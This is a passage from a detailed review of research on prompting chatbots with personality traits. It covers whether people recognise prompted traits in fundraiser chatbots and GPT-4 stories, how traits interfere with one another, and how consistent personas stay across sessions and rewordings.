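| Attitude | 88.6% | 11 | 94% | 0.78 |
| Reasoning style | 73.6% | 12 | 78% | 0.50 |
| Authority | 59.1% | 18 | 65% | 0.26 |

Kappa corrects accuracy for lucky guesses, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It is the accuracy above chance divided by the maximum possible accuracy above chance. On attitude, answers unrelated to the persona would have been right about 47% of the time, not 50%, because some people were unsure. Accuracy was 88.6%, so kappa is (0.886 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.47), or about 0.78.

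About 61 of the 193 people, nearly a third, chose the opposite of what the prompt had asked for, so strict scoring doesn't explain the poor result for authority. The 59% is an average across combinations of traits, and in some of them most people got authority wrong.

The test was easy in one respect, because the questions supplied the labels. Someone who picks "pessimistic" from two options may not have thought of the chatbot that way until asked. But each person saw only one persona, which made the test harder because they had nothing to compare it with. Most people who use a chatbot are in the same position, so these percentages are more relevant to a developer than the word counts.

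The word counts only roughly predicted which traits people would recognise. As expected from the counts, attitude was the easiest to recognise and authority the hardest. But about a quarter of people failed to identify the reasoning style, even though two of the reasoning categories had correlations above 0.9.

### What the personas did to donors

The 360 people in the main study also each talked to one persona for three minutes. They then imagined having €10 to spare and chose how much to give to the charity. Genç and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that optimistic, authoritative and emotional fundraisers would do better than their opposites.

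None of those predictions about donations held up. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personas (p = 0.07), and neither authority nor reasoning style had a significant effect. Pessimists raised slightly more than optimists, contrary to the prediction, but attitude accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations. The researchers report p = 0.05 for this difference and call it marginal. Their test statistic of 3.73 gives about 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In their discussion, they nevertheless write that people who talked to pessimists "donated significantly more", which overstates the result.

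The study had enough participants to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed small ones. The money was also imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own.

The personas had clearer effects on how people felt. This table shows the estimated differences, on a five-point scale for the first three rows and a nine-point scale for mood. A dash means no significant difference.

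| What people reported | Pessimistic, compared with optimistic | Rational, compared with emotional | Submissive, compared with authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | −0.22 | – | – |
| Its competence | −0.37 | +0.36 | – |
| Its benevolence | – | – | +0.21 (marginal) |
| Their own mood | −1.85 | – | – |

Mood changed the most. Pessimistic chatbots made people feel almost two points worse, and a regression on all three traits and their interactions explained about 15% of the variation in mood. Without interactions, the traits explained about 6% of the variation in competence and under 2% of the variation in trust, so donors' trust in the fundraiser depended almost entirely on things other than its persona.

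The lower competence ratings may be due more to the prompt than to pessimism. A fundraiser that believes it is too late for donations to help is doing its job badly, and people may have marked it down for that. A pessimistic fundraiser that warned of losses but thought money could prevent some of them might have got better ratings.

Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimistic chatbots may raise more money because people give to relieve a bad mood, an idea called negative-state relief. They stress that they didn't test this. One of their results doesn't fit the explanation well, since people who reported a better mood gave more, by about €0.52 per point. But it doesn't rule the explanation out, because cheerful people could simply be more generous.

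Many people couldn't tell which chatbots were meant to be authoritative, so the study can't show that a fundraiser's authority has no effect on donations. It shows only that the instruction to be authoritative had no detectable effect. The marginal result for benevolence (p = 0.05) suggests that people may respond to a submissive manner even when they wouldn't call it submissive, but this single result is weak evidence.

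### GPT-4's personalities in stories

Jiang and colleagues tested whether readers could recognise the traits assigned to GPT-4 (the June 2023 snapshot). Each persona had one pole of each Big Five trait, giving 32 combinations. They made ten personas per combination with each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, or 320 per model, using a one-sentence system message that listed the five traits. Each persona completed a personality questionnaire and then wrote an 800-word personal story without mentioning its traits.

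GPT-3.5 mostly failed to follow the instruction not to name the traits. A word search found that about 97% of its stories named one, compared with 32% of GPT-4's. The researchers used only GPT-4 stories for the human test, so they could choose 32 that named no traits, one for each combination. This was a fair way to test recognition, but it doesn't show how readers would have judged GPT-3.5's stories if it had followed the instruction.

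Five people rated the writer of each story on all five traits, from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 or 5 counted as high and 1 or 2 as low. This table shows how often readers were right when they didn't know an AI had written the stories.

| Trait | Single readers | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 68% | 84% |
| Agreeableness | 51% | 69% |
| Conscientiousness, neuroticism, openness | close to 50% | above 50% |

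The paper's abstract reports that people perceived some traits with up to 80% accuracy, which matches the results for the majority vote but not for single readers. Voting improves accuracy because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If five readers are each right 68% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 81% of the time. Chatbot users judge replies on their own, so the single-reader results in the first column matter more for most products.

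Individual readers' ratings correlated significantly with the personas' questionnaire scores on every trait. The correlation was 0.64 for extraversion and between 0.22 and 0.33 for the other four traits. Those four correlations are too weak for a developer to count on any given reader noticing the trait.

In one of the published stories, an unconscientious persona describes being put in charge of a company retreat, scrapping the schedule and leaving everything to chance. The narrator admits to not being "exactly diligent when it came to planning", but only two of the five readers rated the writer as unconscientious. Perhaps the others saw someone bold or spontaneous. Across all 32 stories the average rating for conscientiousness was 3.86, although half the personas were supposed to be unconscientious and a balanced average would have been about 3. Readers seem to have found GPT-4's narrators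 responsible regardless of the prompt.

The readers also disagreed with each other. Jiang and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.11 for extraversion and between −0.03 and 0.04 for the other traits. A developer who asks two colleagues whether a persona "sounds right" could easily get two different answers.

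Readers recognised the traits less well when they knew that an AI had written the stories. For extraversion, the correlation between readers' ratings and questionnaire scores fell from 0.64 to 0.42, and for openness it was no longer significant. Readers who knew also found the stories less personal. Perhaps people look less carefully for a personality when they believe that no person wrote the text. Since users generally know that a chatbot is a machine, the informed readers' results are probably the better guide to real products.

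### Why questionnaires and model judges give higher marks

The same GPT-4 personas showed their assigned traits very clearly on the questionnaire. Jiang and colleagues report the gap between the two poles of each trait in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and psychologists usually call a gap of about 0.8 or more large. On GPT-4, it ranged from 4.22 for agreeableness to 6.30 for openness. Yet openness had the weakest correlation with readers' ratings.

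A model can show a trait more easily on a personality questionnaire than in a story. If its prompt contains "extroverted", it only has to agree with "talks a lot" to get a high score, whereas in a story it has to convey the trait through events and manner.

Many researchers still rely on questionnaires. In *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (2024), researchers gave a personality test 100 times each to an extraverted and an introverted persona. The extraverted one scored higher on extraversion (d = 1.36), and the two did not differ significantly on neuroticism, conscientiousness or openness. This is good evidence that the instruction changed how the model described itself and left those three other traits alone, but it doesn't replace a test with readers.

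Using a model as the judge has a similar problem. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess the traits behind stories GPT-4 had written, it was right about extraversion 97% of the time, compared with 68% for individual human readers. GPT-4 may be better at detecting small cues, or it may judge the stories using the same stereotypes of extraverts that shaped them. Either way, a developer who relied on its judgments would overestimate how visible the trait is to customers.

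### Extraversion is the easy case

Much of the other evidence on human recognition concerns extraversion, partly because researchers already know that readers can recognise it. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), an experiment with a GPT-5 chat model, explains that the researchers chose extraversion because it was the most perceptible of the Big Five traits in language models. That suits an experiment that needs a noticeable persona, but it makes success with extraversion a poor guide to how well readers recognise traits such as submissiveness.

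How well readers recognise a trait depends on the task as well as the trait. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), people saw two AI-generated responses side by side and picked the one that better matched a description. They were right 97% of the time for high or low agreeableness and 88% of the time for extraversion, with 34 people judging each trait. Individual readers of GPT-4's stories had identified agreeableness at close to chance. The models and texts differed, so the format can't explain the whole gap, but comparing two responses is easier than judging one alone. Extra cues may also help. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?* (2025), people reliably told extroverted from introverted virtual characters, which had body language as well as words.

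*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition less directly. In one experiment, 97 people each had two text conversations with GPT-4, which played an extrovert in one and an introvert in the other. The prompts included answers to a personality questionnaire and sample replies. Afterwards, people rated how similar and how close they felt to each chatbot, but they did not have to name its personality.

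On average, readers liked the two chatbots about equally. However, more extroverted readers felt closer to the extroverted chatbot (a correlation of 0.28), which suggests they noticed some difference between the two. The extroverted chatbot's messages were also more positive, so these readers may have been responding to its cheerfulness rather than its extraversion.

No such link appeared for the introvert, where the correlation was 0.02. Similarly, in a companion experiment with 89 people, more anxious participants felt closer to an anxious GPT-4, but less anxious participants didn't feel significantly closer to a calm one. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calm and introversion are harder to convey in a short conversation than worry or high spirits. A chatbot can convey anxiety by talking about its worries, but it has to convey calm through how it talks about other subjects.

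## Why do prompted traits interfere with one another?

People recognised a GPT-4o fundraiser prompted to be submissive as submissive 62% of the time when it was also prompted to be pessimistic, but only 24% when it was prompted to be optimistic. Possible causes of this difference include words that express two traits at once, traits that usually go together in people, readers' assumptions, and patterns that models learn in training. Researchers have partly tested some of these explanations, but the two Delft studies can't show how much each one contributes.

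### The authority instruction in four settings

On GPT-4, the "authoritative" instruction raised Clout, LIWC's score for confident, high-status wording, by about 3.6 points out of 99. This is an average over four kinds of fundraiser, and the effect differed widely between them. Gu and colleagues report coefficients of 1.800 for authority, −1.250 for the attitude-authority interaction, and −1.129 for the reasoning-authority interaction.

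These three numbers are enough to estimate the effect of authority in each setting, given two assumptions. One is that optimistic, authoritative and analytical count as +1 and their opposites as −1. The other is that the three-way interaction is zero, since the paper omits its value as not significant. Switching from submissive to authoritative then changes Clout by

2 × (1.800 − 1.250 × attitude − 1.129 × reasoning)

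For an optimistic, analytical fundraiser, attitude and reasoning are both +1, so the change is 2 × (1.800 − 1.250 − 1.129), or about −1.2 points. The four settings come out like this:

| | Affective | Analytical |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Optimistic | +3.4 | −1.2 |

The same instruction made a gloomy, emotional fundraiser sound much more confident (up 8.4 points) and a cheerful, analytical one slightly less confident (down 1.2). Judging from the significance stars, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.5, which gives each figure in this table a standard error of about 2 points. The drop could therefore easily be due to chance, though the rise is hard to explain that way.

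The details depend on how Gu and colleagues coded the traits. If they coded the poles as 1 and 0, the effects would range from +1.8 to −0.6. If they coded affective as the high pole, the reversal would occur in optimistic, affective fundraisers. But under any of these codings, the authority instruction has its largest effect in one corner of the table and no clear effect in the opposite corner.

### The other interactions in the 2023 results

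This table lists every significant interaction, with stars and dashes used as in the table of main effects.

| LIWC category | Interacting traits | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Attitude × authority | 0.363* | 0.792* |
| Tone | Attitude × reasoning | 0.448** | – |
| Affect | Attitude × authority | 0.193* | – |
| Positive tone | Attitude × authority | 0.234* | 0.325* |
| Anxiety | Attitude × authority | – | −0.029* |
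| Clout | Attitude × authority | – | −1.250* |
| Clout | Reasoning × authority | – | −1.129* |
| All-or-none | Attitude × authority | – | −0.130* |
| Assent | Attitude × authority | 0.217** | 0.406** |
| Assent | Reasoning × authority | – | −0.447** |
| Assent | All three | – | −0.346** |
| Quantity | Reasoning × authority | −0.147* | – |

The paper reports 54 interaction tests for each model, so chance alone would produce about 2.7 significant results. GPT-4 had nine, well above that, although three come from the assent row, which probably contains an error. GPT-3.5 had six, which is less convincing, especially since Tone, affect and positive tone count many of the same words.

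Attitude and authority interacted most often, with 10 of the 15 results. On GPT-4, for example, switching the attitude instruction from pessimistic to optimistic raised Tone by about 4.1 points for authoritative fundraisers but only 1.0 for submissive ones. On GPT-3.5, the same switch raised Tone by 2.3 points for authoritative, analytical fundraisers and lowered it by about 1 point for submissive, affective ones. The attitude instruction looked weak on GPT-3.5 partly because the average combined these opposite effects.

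The interactions also help explain why the "authoritative" instruction seemed to reduce all-or-none words such as "always" on GPT-4. Nearly all of that drop came from the optimistic personas, which used about 5.6 fewer such words per thousand, compared with only 0.4 fewer for the pessimistic ones.

### Which combinations readers misread

For their recognition test on GPT-4o, Genç and colleagues also report how often people were right about each of the eight personas:

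| Persona | People | Attitude | Authority | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, authoritative, emotional | 23 | 96% | 57% | 78% |
| Optimistic, authoritative, rational | 24 | 92% | 79% | 83% |
| Optimistic, submissive, emotional | 25 | 96% | 24% | 76% |
| Optimistic, submissive, rational | 26 | 96% | 23% | 81% |
| Pessimistic, authoritative, emotional | 22 | 77% | 77% | 91% |
| Pessimistic, authoritative, rational | 23 | 65% | 96% | 49% |
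| Pessimistic, submissive, emotional | 26 | 92% | 65% | 92% |
| Pessimistic, submissive, rational | 24 | 92% | 58% | 38% |

The table shows that submissiveness failed in optimists, and also that people recognised a rational style 82% of the time in optimists but only 43% in pessimists. Both gaps are more than four standard errors wide, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only about 50 people on each side of each comparison.

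When the fundraiser was authoritative, people recognised pessimism 71% of the time, compared with 92% when it was submissive. Genç and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that people recognised attitude with high accuracy in every condition.

The share of people who identified all three of a persona's traits cannot be higher than the share who identified the hardest one. The table therefore shows that at most 23% of the people who met the optimistic, submissive, rational fundraiser recognised the whole persona. Applying the same limit to each persona gives a maximum of 51% overall. The true figure is probably lower, but even 51% is well below the 89% for attitude alone.

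A prompted trait can affect people even when they don't recognise it. The 360 people in the donation study found optimistic, rational fundraisers the least risky to deal with and pessimistic, rational ones the most risky (p = 0.03 for the interaction). Pessimistic, rational fundraisers also left people with the most unpleasant feelings about the cause, and optimistic, emotional ones with the most pleasant (p < 0.01). So the instruction to be rational seems to have changed how people responded to pessimists, although most people who met a rational pessimist did not call it rational. The traits did not interact significantly in their effects on donations or on people's own mood.

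### Words that express two traits

Some of the 2023 interactions may occur because LIWC's dictionaries share words. Gu and colleagues suggested measuring how many words the relevant categories share in the chatbots' replies, but did not do so. It is therefore unclear how many of the interactions would be obvious to a reader.

People don't use LIWC to form impressions, so its overlapping dictionaries can't directly explain why people misread the GPT-4o fundraisers. But the 2026 prompts introduced a similar overlap into the replies themselves. Pessimists had to use negative words such as "worried" and "suffering", which also sound emotional, so a rational pessimist had to sound unemotional while using those words.

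The authority instruction had a similar problem. The published outline of the prompt gives "data-driven authority" as an example of an authoritative speaking style, although citing data was meant to signal rational reasoning. People recognised authoritative fundraisers 87% of the time when they were also rational and 67% of the time when they were emotional. The overlap in the prompt could explain this difference, but the researchers did not test a version without the overlap.

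A method described by Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *UPLex*, makes this kind of conflict easy to see. It controls a model's personality by changing the probabilities of words as the model writes, without a persona instruction. The researchers first collected answers written to be high or low on each Big Five trait. They then gave each word a score for each trait, depending on which answers it appeared in. During writing, the program multiplies a word's probability by

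1 + α(β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + β₃L₃ + β₄L₄ + β₅L₅)

and then rescales the probabilities. Each L is the word's score for one trait, each β sets how far to raise or lower that trait, and α sets the overall strength.

Suppose that α is 1 and that a word scores 0.3 for both openness and extraversion. Raising both traits by 1 multiplies the word's probability by 1.6. Raising openness by 1 and lowering extraversion by 1 multiplies it by 1, so the two changes cancel out. This combination only affects words that score differently for the two traits. Prompting doesn't add up scores in this way, but a prompted model also has to find words that express one trait without suggesting the opposite of another.

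### Traits that go together in people

Psychologists treat cheerfulness and assertiveness as parts of the same Big Five trait, extraversion. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) uses "cheerful", "bold" and "assertive" to describe high extraversion, and "gloomy", "timid" and "unassertive" to describe low extraversion.

If human writing follows the same pattern, a model's training data will contain more examples of cheerful, assertive people than of cheerful, timid ones. An optimistic, submissive fundraiser or a pessimistic, authoritative one would then be an unusual character for the model to write. In the GPT-4o results, people recognised submissiveness less often than usual in the optimistic fundraisers, and pessimism less often than usual in the authoritative ones.

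*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether setting one trait also changes others. Its test, TRAIT, has 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and covers the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. One question is about what to do when inviting friends along has made a once-peaceful walk too social. Two of the four answers suit someone high on the trait being tested, and two suit someone low on it.

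Lee and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be high or low on a single trait and then measured several. Agreeableness tended to fall when the Dark Triad traits rose, and the three dark traits rose and fell together. Studies of people have found the same pattern, but it was stronger in GPT-3.5. The researchers suspect that naming a trait so explicitly in the prompt exaggerates the pattern.

This is good evidence that an instruction to show one trait can also produce related ones, but it doesn't show that human writing is the cause. The traits also overlap by definition, since low empathy is part of psychopathy and altruism is part of agreeableness. GPT-4 also wrote the questions, so its stereotypes may have strengthened the pattern.

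GPT-3.5's traits were hard to separate even when no one had asked it for a personality. Serapio-García and colleagues gave several models two different Big Five questionnaires, using prompts that varied only in wording and in short biographies such as "My favorite holiday is Halloween". Scores for the same trait should agree across the two questionnaires and be less closely related to scores for other traits. This table shows the average correlations, ignoring the sign of correlations between different traits.

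| | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The researchers required a difference of at least 0.40 to treat a model's traits as sufficiently distinct. GPT-4o met this threshold, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did not.

### What readers infer

Genç and colleagues suggest that the interference may come partly from how readers perceive the traits. They propose, but did not test, that optimism may convey a confidence that hides signs of submissiveness and that pessimism may seem emotional in itself.

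Pessimism made rational fundraisers harder to recognise but emotional ones easier, raising accuracy for the latter from 77% to 92%. This would happen if pessimism pushed people's answers towards "emotional" whatever the fundraiser's reasoning style.

Authority fits this explanation less well. People recognised authoritative optimists 68% of the time and authoritative pessimists 87% of the time. If optimism simply made every fundraiser sound confident, the authoritative optimists should have been especially easy to recognise. Optimism seems to have blurred the difference between commanding and submissive fundraisers, not just made both sound more commanding.

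Another possible explanation is that the model may have followed the submissive instruction less closely when writing as an optimist. To find out, researchers could edit the replies so that optimists and pessimists apologized and asked permission equally often. If readers still missed the submissiveness in optimists, the readers' own inferences would be the more likely cause.

### The model's trained default

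Companies train chat models to be helpful, and this training may give them a default personality that competes with the prompted one. Lee and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing versions of Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta. Training on example instructions and responses raised its agreeableness by 22.9 points out of 100 and its conscientiousness by 10.4. Further training on people's or models' preferences between pairs of responses changed no trait by more than 2.7 points.

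Some traits are harder to prompt than others. Across four chat models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, prompts for the high end of a trait scored 85.6 on average, but prompts for high neuroticism scored only 72.3. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) reports that five open-weight models, which anyone can download, also had trouble consistently expressing neuroticism, antagonism and a lack of conscientiousness.

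A default of cheerful helpfulness does not fully explain the Delft results. Such a default should make submissiveness either easy or hard to produce in general, but people recognised it much more often in pessimistic personas than in optimistic ones. It is also unclear whether the default is cheerful, because the training that made Llama2-7B more agreeable also lowered its extraversion by 22.9 points.

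Defaults may matter more for traits that a prompt leaves out. Reusens and colleagues gave models a persona of one kind, such as an occupation, and checked whether other characteristics stayed the same across replies. They measured this with entropy, which is 0 when every reply gets the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly split. Llama-3.3 70B's entropy for happiness was 0.05 when the prompt gave it only an occupation and 0.07 when the prompt made it happy or sad.

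The model's mood was about as consistent when the prompt named only a job as when it named a mood. Reusens and colleagues attribute such effects to stereotypes and model defaults. The model's political stance, however, remained inconsistent, with an entropy of 0.74. Still, a developer who leaves a trait out of the prompt shouldn't assume that the chatbot will be neutral on it.

### Asking for five traits at once

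Serapio-García and colleagues compared setting one Big Five trait with setting all five at once. They described each trait with a list of adjectives and adjusted the strength with words such as "a bit" or "extremely". In the single-trait test, they set one trait to each of nine levels and left the others out. In the multi-trait test, every prompt set all five traits to extremely high or extremely low, which gives 32 profiles. They combined each profile with 50 short biographies to produce 1,600 prompts. For each prompt, the model answered a 300-statement personality questionnaire, one statement at a time.

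The table shows the gap between the median scores for the lowest and highest settings. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the largest possible gap is 4.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo, one trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo, all five | GPT-4o, one trait | GPT-4o, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.05 | 2.14 | 3.88 | 3.34 |
| Agreeableness | 2.67 | 0.72 | 3.59 | 2.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.60 | 0.63 | 3.62 | 2.20 |
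| Neuroticism | 1.90 | 0.60 | 3.33 | 2.24 |
| Openness | 2.09 | 0.82 | 3.30 | 2.37 |
| Average | 2.46 | 0.98 | 3.54 | 2.52 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo lost about 60% of its range when the prompt set all five traits, while GPT-4o lost about 29%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, an instruction to be extremely conscientious worked well alone but moved the score by less than one point when the prompt included four other traits.

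The shrinkage could occur because a longer prompt gives the model more instructions to follow, or because some of those instructions conflict. For example, the researchers' full adjective list has "cheerful" for high extraversion and "depressed" for high neuroticism, and few people are both very cheerful and very depressed. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. One way to do so would be to compare profiles whose traits usually go together with profiles whose traits usually don't, since the prompts would be about equally long.

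Extraversion persisted best in both models when other traits were prompted alongside it. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest this is because extraversion is so widely understood and there is a large vocabulary to express it, but they did not test the idea.

The single-trait results show better separation. When the researchers prompted Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, a Google model, for one trait, its scores on the others stayed fairly stable. Conscientiousness and neuroticism scores changed the most when the prompt targeted another trait, but they changed less than when it targeted them directly. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' GPT-3.5 results, but the two studies used different models and tests. On a questionnaire, a model describes itself, whereas on TRAIT it chooses what to do, and a trait might affect its choices without changing its self-description.

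Li and colleagues also changed several traits at once, on Llama2-13b-chat. In eight combinations of two, three or four traits, every score they report moved in the intended direction. But the changes were small, as these examples on a five-point scale show:

| What they changed | Openness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait at a time | −0.530 | −0.425 | +0.165 |
| Openness down, neuroticism up | −0.305 | not reported | +0.085 |
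| Extraversion down, neuroticism up | not reported | −0.495 | +0.045 |

Openness and neuroticism moved less in these pairs than alone, although extraversion moved slightly more. Llama2-13b-chat also scored its own answers.

Li and colleagues tested only trait combinations that should be easy to produce. Each combination raised neuroticism and lowered some of the other four traits, which tend to be lower in people with higher neuroticism. They left out conflicting combinations, such as high openness with low extraversion, because they could not have told whether a poor result came from their method or from the relationship between the traits. That is a sensible way to test the method, but we can infer little from it about a persona such as an optimistic, submissive fundraiser.

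### Why testing each trait alone is not enough

With two poles per trait, *k* traits give 2^*k* possible personas, so ten traits give 1,024. Both Delft word-count tests used 100 replies per persona. At that rate, testing all 1,024 personas would take 102,400 replies.

Testing one trait at a time takes much less work, but with five traits it would miss 26 possible interactions. A developer who tested the "submissive" instruction only on pessimistic fundraisers would expect about 62% of people to recognise the submissiveness. If the developer then made the fundraiser optimistic, that figure might fall to 24%, even with the same "submissive" instruction.

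A company with one chatbot needs to test only the exact persona it plans to use, not every combination of traits. It needs to retest that persona after changing any trait, even one that seems unrelated to the trait it cares about.

Researchers who want to compare traits could save work by testing every pair and assuming that interactions among three or more are negligible. The 2023 word counts give that assumption some support, since only one of 36 three-way tests was significant, and it was in the doubtful assent row. The 2026 study gives it less support, because how pleasant or unpleasant people felt about the charity's cause depended on a three-way interaction of attitude, authority and reasoning (p < 0.001), which testing only pairs would have missed.

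## Does the same instruction give the same persona in a new session or in other words?

Recent models given a detailed persona describe themselves in nearly the same way in every new session, but rewording the persona can noticeably change the result. There is less evidence on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because much of the repeated testing on those models used no persona.

A persona can change from one session to the next for three reasons. The model samples different words in each session, someone rewords the persona or the questions, or the company running the model changes something on its servers while the model's name and version stay the same.

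### What ten sessions per persona can show

Gu and colleagues held ten sessions with each fundraiser but don't report how much those sessions varied, and their regression has no term for the session. Their results therefore show average differences between personas but not how consistent each persona was across sessions.

Grouping replies into sessions also reduces how much the replies can prove. The model rereads its earlier replies before writing the next one, so a gushing first reply makes a gushing second one more likely. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the variation that lies between sessions. With *m* replies per session, it increases the variance of an average by a factor called the design effect:

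design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Nobody has published ρ for the Delft fundraisers. If ρ was 0.2, the design effect with ten replies per session would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 100 replies from each persona would then carry about as much information as 100/2.8 ≈ 36 independent replies.

A design effect of 2.8 makes standard errors about 1.67 times as large. If the researchers treated replies from the same session as independent, a result they reported as p = 0.01 should have been about p = 0.12. If they averaged the replies within each session first, their p-values already account for the correlation between those replies.

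Longer sessions would barely help. With the same ρ, ten sessions of 100 replies each would be equivalent to about 48 independent replies, and no session length could raise that above 50. A hundred sessions of one reply each would be equivalent to 100, but they would only test how the fundraiser opens a conversation.

Customers would notice the resemblance too. Suppose single replies have a standard deviation of 20 points on some score. The averages of ten-reply sessions would have a standard deviation of 6.3 points if the replies were independent, but 10.6 points if ρ were 0.2, so some customers would get a distinctly stronger or weaker persona than others.

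### New sessions with the same prompt

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of prompted personas across sessions. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.1, to play people with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They worded each persona three ways and started 50 new conversations for every combination of model, persona and wording, using the providers' default temperatures.

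In each conversation, the model described a workday in the first person and filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Three models then rated the description without seeing the persona instruction. As a check, five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings closely matched the models' ratings.

| Persona | Questionnaire average | Standard deviation | Rating of the description | Standard deviation |
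|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| High | 29.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 2.7 |

The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in questionnaire scores and 89.5% of the variation in ratings. These shares are high partly because the low and high personas were so far apart. Based on the averages and standard deviations in the table, the persona would have explained about 71% of the variation in questionnaire scores with only the moderate and high personas. That comparison is closer to what a developer faces when trying to get "confident" instead of "very confident".

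A few sessions also strayed far from the assigned persona. GPT OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, usually played the low persona well, but at least one of its descriptions was rated 18, which would be normal for someone with moderate or high symptoms. An average over 50 sessions hides such a failure, but the user in that session still gets the wrong persona.

Other tests of prompted personas have found similar consistency. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) tested each simulated patient on a symptom questionnaire in 50 independent runs. For five of six models, the standard deviation averaged 2–4% of the mean score. However, the simulated patients tended to score higher than the published cases they represented, an error that repeating the test could not reveal because the models made it every time.

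*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave personas a Big Five questionnaire twice, with nothing happening in between. Scores on GPT-5.5 moved by an average of 0.064 points per trait. They moved by 0.100 points when the persona went through an invented life event and reflected on it before the second questionnaire. Repeating the questionnaire alone therefore produced more than half as much change as the apparent "growth" after a life event.

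Prompted personas can even be more consistent than is realistic. Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from the profiles of real survey participants in *Answering the persona, not the person*. Real people with the same profile often disagree, but repeated runs of a persona reproduced little of that disagreement. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that their profiles left unexplained. This consistency is a problem for researchers simulating a survey, but it is probably useful to a company that wants a dependable fundraiser.

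All these models are newer than GPT-4, and only the ADHD study also rated free writing. Its personas were also more detailed than the one-word traits in the 2023 Delft prompts. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that their moderate persona varied most because it left the models more room for interpretation. A one-word instruction such as "submissive" probably leaves much room too.

### Rewording the persona

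Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that the wording of the persona explained just 0.5% of the variation in questionnaire scores, which makes wording look unimportant. The averages for each version suggest otherwise:

| Wording of the persona | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| The same description, rephrased | 19.3 | 28.6 |
| Ratings on a seven-point scale | 15.1 | 30.1 |

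Replacing words with numerical ratings lowered the moderate persona's score by 6 points and raised the high persona's by about 2. The statistical model estimated a single effect for each wording across all personas, so these opposite shifts partly cancelled out. It counted the remaining effect of wording as unexplained variation between conversations. The results therefore understate the effect of wording and overstate chance differences between sessions.

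GPT-3.5 was much more sensitive to how an instruction introduced a personality. Huang and colleagues tried to give GPT-3.5 Turbo ten personalities, each extremely high or low on one Big Five trait, in three ways:

- They put the personality in the prompt as the answer to a multiple-choice question.
- They had the model write a short description of the personality and included it in the prompt.
- They told the model outright to be that kind of person.

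Only the direct order clearly moved the questionnaire results away from the model's default. Having the model first list the characteristics of the personality made no significant difference, and stories meant to create a happy or anxious mood had little effect. A developer who gives GPT-3.5 a biography and expects it to infer the role may therefore get the default persona.

Huang and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to play 16 heroes and villains. The heroes' results looked much like the model's default, which the researchers attribute to the model's positive bias. This makes an agreeable persona hard to test, since the model might give the same answers if it ignored the instruction.

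### Rewording and reordering the questions

Huang and colleagues tested different wordings of the same questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo, without a persona, as part of their 2,500 questionnaire settings. They set the temperature to zero, so nearly all the variation came from the input.

The model's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. About 3% of the settings gave very different results, and nearly all of these settings used Arabic or Chinese with numbered answers in descending order. The researchers judged the model's reliability satisfactory.

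Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 25 open-weight models 71 questionnaire statements in 250 random orders, and tested 100 rewordings of each statement. Most tests used temperature zero and the default assistant. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers had standard deviations above 0.3. These experiments did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

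The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tosato and colleagues measured variation in answers to single statements, while Huang and colleagues measured variation in trait scores, which average eight to ten statements. If answers vary independently, averaging nine of them cuts the standard deviation to a third, so 0.3 per statement would become 0.1 per trait. That is less than Huang and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, but their test was harsher because it changed the language and answer labels.

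They also chose different standards. Huang and colleagues compared the model's variation with the differences between people. That standard is lenient, because a model that varied that much would have no consistent personality. A better comparison is how much one person's score varies when they retake the test. If a questionnaire has a retest reliability of 0.8 and people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, one person's score typically varies by 0.7 × √0.2, or about 0.31. By that standard, GPT-3.5's default personality was roughly as steady as a person's.

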